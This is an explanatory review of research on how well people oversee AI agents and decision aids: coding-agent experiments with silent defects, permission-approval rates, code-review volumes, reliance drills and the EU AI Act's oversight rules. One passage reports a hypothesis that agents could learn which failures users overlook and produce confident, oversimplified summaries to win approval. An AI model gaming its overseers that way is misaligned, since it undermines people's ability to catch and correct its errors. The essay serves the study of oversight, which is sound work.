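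Wrong code from a language model usually looks as fluent as right code. An agent that tests its own work also removes many of the most obvious mistakes, so the remaining defects are more likely to be silent failures. To find one, the programmer has to work out what could be wrong and then test for it, which is different from noticing an abnormal gauge reading.

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents heavily. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

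### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail and was pointed out in a comment.

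Participants could read and edit the code, test it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the program had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect made it ignore refunds. Running the task's example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

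Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%). They were hardly more confident when they had fixed it, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which programs to inspect again.

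They had rarely skipped checking altogether. In only six of the 71 tasks did they rely on the required checks alone. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got each time:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made no check aimed at a particular risk, and the defect remained | 29 |
| Checked for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
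| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The first row includes people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. An agent that got a requirement wrong while writing the code may well get it wrong again while checking, so its answer is not independent evidence that the code is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. People who find a defect also need time to correct it and test the program again, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of looking would have exposed the remaining defects.

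Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who failed), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Visible activity was a poor sign of attention, as it was for the circuit-board inspectors who kept moving the mouse. Measures of gaze, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish participants who succeeded from those who failed.

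### Skill, feedback and visible failures

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who use agents regularly may learn how to instruct them but not where their code goes wrong.

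After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the two effects can't be separated because every participant had both.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (9.1%). The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

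Even that may claim too much. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If a failure sharpened their attention and the effect then wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The published figures also don't quite add up. The paper reports that participants fixed 40% of silent defects that came after a visible failure, or 14 of 35, but the two groups contain only 13 successes. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

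### Was reliance to blame?

Everyone in the experiment worked with an agent, so participants might have made the same mistakes in their own code or missed them in a colleague's. Some defects were also much harder to find than others. Participants fixed the refund defect in 75% of cases, but only 8% fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged classes held back to back.

The experiment therefore measures how often people catch an agent's silent defects, but not how much reliance on the agent reduced that rate. The 1999 flight experiment could measure this reduction because half of the students had no automated aid. To do the same, a programming experiment would need a comparison group who wrote the same functions themselves, or who reviewed the same code believing a colleague had written it.

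People might oversee agents more or less attentively in ordinary work than they did in the experiment. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, and participants saw it fail, which should have made them more suspicious than a reliable agent would. But the tasks were short exercises with little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

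### Approving an agent's commands

Some agents ask for permission before they act, so people can stop a mistake before it does harm. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people had stopped reading. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

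The decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because a destructive command in the test environment could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic had an interest in finding that human review works badly, because it published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

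Many users had already turned off the approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses them. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people gradually let the agent do more without approval. New users let it act freely in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. The study treats this as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just have changed the default settings to suit themselves.

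Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they do so when something seems unusual. That would be a sensible way to supervise, although it would miss failures that show no unusual signs. The settings may also explain part of the difference, because users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it.

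### More code than people can review

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

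The company reached the goal in ten months, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

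Although these percentages fell, the total amount of human reviewing rose because the volume grew so much. The table gives approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the volume grew.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

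Reviews with a written comment increased by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Individual reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed reviewing as before, while most of the additional code was approved without comment or had no human review. This was partly company policy, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

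A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve without comment, so these figures don't show how many approvals were inattentive. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, so they probably didn't read them all as carefully as before.

Reviewers did not seem to be more lenient towards pull requests written with AI than towards others. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those written with AI were about as likely to receive a human review as the rest, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

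*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations. The human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Comments per 1,000 lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, including on code with no detected AI use. AI may still have written some of that code, and longer changes lower the ratio even if reviewers comment as much as before.

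### What merge and revert rates can show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. These figures are somewhat reassuring, because a sudden collapse in quality would probably have affected them. But they are a poor measure of attention because they also depend on how good the code was before review.

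In an invented example, 10% of proposed changes are defective and reviewers catch 60% of the defects, so 4% of all proposed changes are defective and get through. If a better agent reduces the defective share to 5% but reviewers catch only 20% of the defects, the figure is still 4%. The revert rate would probably stay the same too, even though the share of defects that reviewers miss has doubled from 40% to 80%.

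Reverts also reflect only the defects that somebody found and fixed by undoing a change. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the company, but their share of pull requests fell because other kinds of work grew faster. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author submitted bug fixes no more often than new features, which is weak evidence against a large rise in new defects.

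Quick merging is equally ambiguous evidence of careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. The agents may also have received simpler tasks.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a record that somebody approved a change is weak evidence of effective oversight. The share of known defects that reviewers catch is much more informative, and both the Python experiment and Anthropic's test with a dangerous command measured it.

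### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way companies design and deploy agents undermines the oversight they expect people to provide.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with workload. A person using an agent is trying to get their own work done, but must also judge each step, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts. They cite Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who found that experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who supervise agents.

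Mitchell and colleagues add that this could become a feedback loop. Companies often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would give users even less reason to look closely. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to overlook.

The field evidence best supports the argument about workload. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, especially after many earlier requests, and the reviewers at He and colleagues' company could not keep up with the volume of code. Some participants in the Python experiment also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

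There is much less evidence that overseeing agents erodes people's ability to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and partly on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. In the Python experiment, participants did better in the second half of the session, and those who used agents more in their own work did no worse than the others.

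These results don't refute the claim, because 36 people are too few to detect a modest loss and a single session is too short to detect a gradual one. He et al. followed developers for 28 months but did not test whether reviewers could still find defects. Unaided adenoma detection declined in Poland, which fits the claim, but the cause could be habit rather than lost skill.

The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it. It would arise only if developers rewarded agents for winning approval without checking whether the approved work was right. Developers of coding agents can also reward them for code that passes tests, which should weaken the loop but would not penalise defects that the tests miss.

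### When is selective checking sensible?

As agents improve, reading everything they produce becomes a poor use of time, as it does with any reliable machine. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating work. Before the programming experiment, they interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake.

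Anthropic's users appear to be selective too, since they rejected plans far more often than individual commands. Focusing on plans makes sense because correcting one can prevent many wrong steps. But people may also reject a plan because they changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% rejection rate is not a count of errors caught.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for the decisions that need it, but they are less confident that people will learn to do this by themselves. They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

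Whether people adapt may depend on what they find out about their mistakes. Participants in the Python experiment improved after seeing how their solutions had performed, while experience with agents elsewhere gave them no detectable advantage. In ordinary work, people may never learn about an agent's silent failures. If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and four out of five of those failures are silent, a developer who never discovers the silent ones will think it fails on only 1%. The developer may then check less than they should, even if they are trying to match their effort to the risk.

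Selective checking also has to cover the work where mistakes could do the most damage. By April 2026, nearly a third of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company received no human review. That could be sensible if the changes were simple and easy to undo, but not if they affected payments or passwords. The published figures don't separate pull requests by how much damage a defect could do, so we can't tell whether the company was using its reviewers' limited time well.

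## What keeps people attentive, and what does it cost?

Warning people that a machine can fail does little by itself to keep them checking it. The students in the 1999 flight experiment received such a warning but still followed an average of 3.9 of six wrong directives. Most other remedies change people's experience with the machine, how much of the task they do themselves, what they are accountable for, or what they see before they decide. All of these take time or money, and some also make people reject more of the machine's correct output, so a remedy can help people catch more errors and still not be worth using.

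### Meeting failures in training

People who work with a reliable machine come to expect that checking it will find nothing wrong. Training can expose them to failures they would rarely see in ordinary work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this with 24 people on the simulated life-support system. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked it significantly more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to establish whether the extra checking prevented commission errors.

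Showing trainees a few failures may be enough to keep them attentive. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than correct performance did. The training can therefore be short, but it is also easy to overdo. Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors among the reasons people ignore accurate advice. If an aid errs in one case in 200 but trainees see it err in two cases out of ten, they see errors 40 times as often as they would in real use. An instructor can tell them the true rate, but they may still judge the aid by what they saw.

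Instructors can also rehearse only the failures they anticipate. The Navy anticipated one when it wrote in a manual that Aegis crews should doubt their identification equipment.

### Handing the task back

People who take over an automated task for a while have to look at it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether this helps them catch failures later. They used the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks from the earlier flight simulations, over three half-hour sessions. All groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some participants monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

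In one group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly got the task back, and this also worked. It spares everyone else the extra work, but it requires knowing who is monitoring poorly. That was easy in the simulation because the software regularly missed faults. A real machine may not fail for months, so there may be no missed failures to count. Researchers have also used brain activity or heart rate to decide when to hand a task back. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, object that the necessary sensors are invasive and fragile.

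During ten minutes of manual control, the person works harder and may do the task worse than the machine would. This is acceptable on a quiet stretch of a flight but not in an emergency. Regular periods of manual control might also preserve skill, although the 1996 experiment was too short to test that.

Organisations can also keep people alert by using a machine that fails more often. Varying the software's reliability improved monitoring in the 1993 experiment, and Harvard D3's summary of Dell'Acqua's study reports that recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. But a machine that fails more often also gives people more errors to catch. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and people miss 80% of its errors. Then 1.6% of all cases go wrong. If an employer replaces it with an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, people must miss fewer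 than 16% of its errors to bring the overall rate below 1.6%.

### Making people answerable

People have more reason to check an automated teammate's work when they will have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people answer for presumably matters, since a reviewer whose manager looks only at speed has a good reason to check less.

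The professional pilots in Mosier's 1998 experiment did not improve when the researchers made them accountable. They may already have felt fully accountable, since a pilot who makes a serious mistake can lose their licence or die.

Accountability is more promising where two people share the checking. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, the prospect of individual feedback removed the loss that came from sharing the task. An organisation with two reviewers could record separately what each one finds. This takes little effort, but it works only if someone eventually learns which errors were present.

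People who are blamed for missing errors, but not for rejecting correct answers, will tend to reject too many answers. Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations can shift responsibility for a failure onto overseers who had no real power to prevent it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI grading system. The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and make a meaningful contribution. The paper uses these wishes to guide the design of oversight work, but the workshops did not test whether fulfilling them makes people catch more errors.

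### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who has already written down an answer can compare it with the machine's. If the two differ, the person has a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These arrangements reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the arrangements that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings might remove the most effective one. The arrangements were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

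Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%.

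When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the underreliance rate rose to 64.5%. The players apparently took the agreement as confirmation. Gor and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much committing to an answer beforehand contributed to the underreliance, or whether it helped keep overreliance low.

The main drawback is that the person has to do the whole task before getting any help, which loses most of the time the machine would save. Working this way would make sense for a radiologist with a difficult scan, but hardly for an air-defence crew with a minute to decide. A programmer can't write an entire program before reading an agent's version, but could write down a few tests first. The Python experiment gives some reason to think this would help, because many participants who missed the defect had never checked for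 any particular risk.

### Showing reasons or showing evidence

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations, which are supposed to let people see when a machine's reasoning is bad, may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

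The review found stronger evidence for getting people to verify the advice themselves. However, it left out conference papers, where much of the research on AI interfaces appears. Explanations also range from a highlighted patch on an X-ray to a page of argument, so an overall conclusion about them can hide the few designs that work.

Jain and colleagues tested some of these designs separately in their fact-checking experiments. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone, so following it blindly would have made them less accurate. Labels, explanations and confidence scores led people to rely on the AI too much. Search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The overall results imply that people with this evidence judged about 85% of the 280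 sentences correctly.

The likely reason is that people have to draw their own conclusion from evidence, whereas an explanation justifies one already drawn. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's analysis when they mean to support it. They propose prompting people to reflect or automating less of the decision, but they don't test either proposal. Evidence also takes longer to read than a verdict, and its benefit faded with practice.

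Some explanations are useful. The trivia teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the players also trusted features such as quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Confidence scores helped little, because when the players and the AI disagreed, the scores were hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

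Supervisors often see summaries of other people's work with AI. In *Designing for Oversight*, Narayanan and Feigh (2026) investigated how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect human supervision in decision-making teams. The two could easily interact if a team accepts an AI's conclusion without checking it and the supervisor sees only a green status light. The supervisor can read the light faster than the ten measurements behind it, but has nothing to check it against. Gaube and colleagues cite the study among work on why complex and opaque AI systems need new forms of oversight.

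### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera in a car can track the driver's eyes and trigger a warning when the driver looks away for too long. In three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) tested reminders to supervise the car. After half an hour of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

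The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Monitoring drivers' gaze cannot correct a false belief about what the car will do, even if it keeps them looking at the road.

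How well a camera keeps a driver's eyes on the road depends on its settings. Ford's BlueCruise classified a driver as attentive after glances of only 0.2 seconds. A stricter rule would catch more inattention, but it would also interrupt drivers who were checking a mirror or a junction. People who get many pointless warnings may learn to ignore them. A camera pointed at the driver's face also raises privacy questions that a steering-wheel sensor does not.

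### Planting mistakes

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people with reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly degrades an AI's output and sees whether the user notices. Phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails, work in a similar way.

To run a drill, the investigator first chooses a mistake that is serious but not too obvious, and introduces it by editing the AI's output or instructing the AI to mislead. The investigator then checks whether someone can stop the drill before it does harm. Afterwards, the investigator corrects any damage, tells the user what happened and looks for side effects. A user who fails the drill gets a warning and, if the problem continues, training. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or withdraw the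 AI.

Hunter and colleagues give no trial results, so their work does not yet show whether drills make people more attentive. The mechanism they propose is plausible, though. If an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants an error in one in 100, a person who checks 1,000 outputs can expect to find about 11 errors instead of one. Rewards for finding planted errors also avoid the incentive problem in Yin's model.

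The evidence on phishing simulations is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare provider for eight months. Training people after they fell for a simulated phishing email reduced later failures by less than two percentage points. Drills on AI output might work better if reviewers, unlike employees reading email, expect to find errors.

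A single drill is also a poor test of a person. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, so measuring it requires knowing how well people do alone. In the circuit-board experiment, people working alone missed about 15% of the five defects that the robot later left unmarked. About one careful inspector in seven would therefore fail a drill based on one such defect, while someone who rejected everything would always pass. A fair drill therefore needs several planted errors and a count of the correct outputs that people wrongly reject.

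Drills could have serious side effects. Staff may become anxious, distrust a good system or switch to an AI that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and would never run them on live nuclear command systems.

### Reviewing a sample of automatic decisions

Software that sorts security alerts closes many of them without anyone looking. Conklin and colleagues cite industry figures that the average security team receives 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them. Their proposal is for submarines, where one sailor would watch for cyberattacks alongside other duties.

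The software would estimate the sailor's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. When the sailor was busy, it would handle more of the low-value alerts by itself. Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could get the sailor into the habit of approving everything, so they would require the sailor to review a periodic sample of the alerts the software had handled. It would also log every alert it had hidden.

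They have not tested the design. Its central claim is that a submarine's surroundings predict how well people review alerts, which they describe as a hypothesis. They also say that forced reviews would make the automation's reliability vary, which improved monitoring in the 1993 study. But reviewing alerts doesn't change how often the software is wrong, so forced reviews are more like handing the task back to a person for a while.

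Having a person review a sample of the software's decisions won't catch many errors directly. Suppose the software closes 3,000 alerts a day and is wrong about one in 1,000, and a person reviews 1% of them. The daily sample of 30 alerts will include a wrong one about once every 33 days, by which time the software will have closed about 100 real threats. Sampling is more useful for giving reviewers practice and for estimating the error rate. Because almost all the decisions they see will be correct, reviewers may become careless unless the organisation adds planted errors to the sample.

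### When people rely too little

Being more suspicious of AI does not always improve decisions. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reviews studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews in which people assisted by an accurate AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. It suggests this happens because people responsible for a decision want to contribute something, underestimate how good the AI is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's.

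Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) call a lack of reliance on alarm systems a common problem and note that accidents in high-technology workplaces often follow inadequate responses to alarms. Both accounts fit Vaccaro's meta-analysis. But the same person can overrule an AI too often when it is right and still miss the rare case when it is badly wrong.

The trivia teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering by itself, and their timing showed both overreliance and underreliance. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best possible timing. Teams muted the AI too late 73% of the time, after it might already have lost them points. They muted it too early only 18% of the time, but by almost ten questions on average in a round of 20, so underreliance was the less common but larger error. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

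The two errors may also have different consequences. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the more serious of the two in health care, where a confident wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose and caution is usually safe. That holds when caution means asking a colleague, but not when it means ignoring a correct warning about an emergency.

A checking procedure can catch more errors and still lose money. In an invented example, an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them are wrong, and each uncaught error costs $500. A new procedure raises the share of errors that people catch from 40% to 70%. It also adds $1 of work to every output and makes people reject another 1% of the correct ones, each of which costs $100 to redo.

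| Effect of the new procedure | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| More errors caught | 30 | +$15,000 |
| Extra checking | 10,000 outputs | −$10,000 |
| More correct outputs rejected | 99 | −$9,900 |
| Total | | −$4,900 |

The procedure catches far more errors but still loses $4,900. It would pay for itself only if each uncaught error cost more than about $663.

The procedure could also pay for itself if the organisation used it selectively. If half of the errors occur in the riskiest fifth of the outputs, applying the procedure only there would catch 15 more errors and save $7,500. The extra checks and wrong rejections would cost about $3,950, leaving a net gain of about $3,550. This depends on knowing which outputs are risky, and the organisation can only find out whether that judgement is still right by checking a sample of the rest.

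### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and stop the system.

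The requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Awareness is a modest aim, because people who knew that a machine could fail often still followed its errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks for more in its guidance. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a procedural formality, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

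A company could show awareness with a training record or a notice on the screen. To show that the overseer improves outcomes, it would have to compare decisions made with and without the overseer, and include the correct outputs the overseer rejected. Gaube and colleagues point out that regulators still lack workable criteria for testing whether oversight meets the law's requirements.
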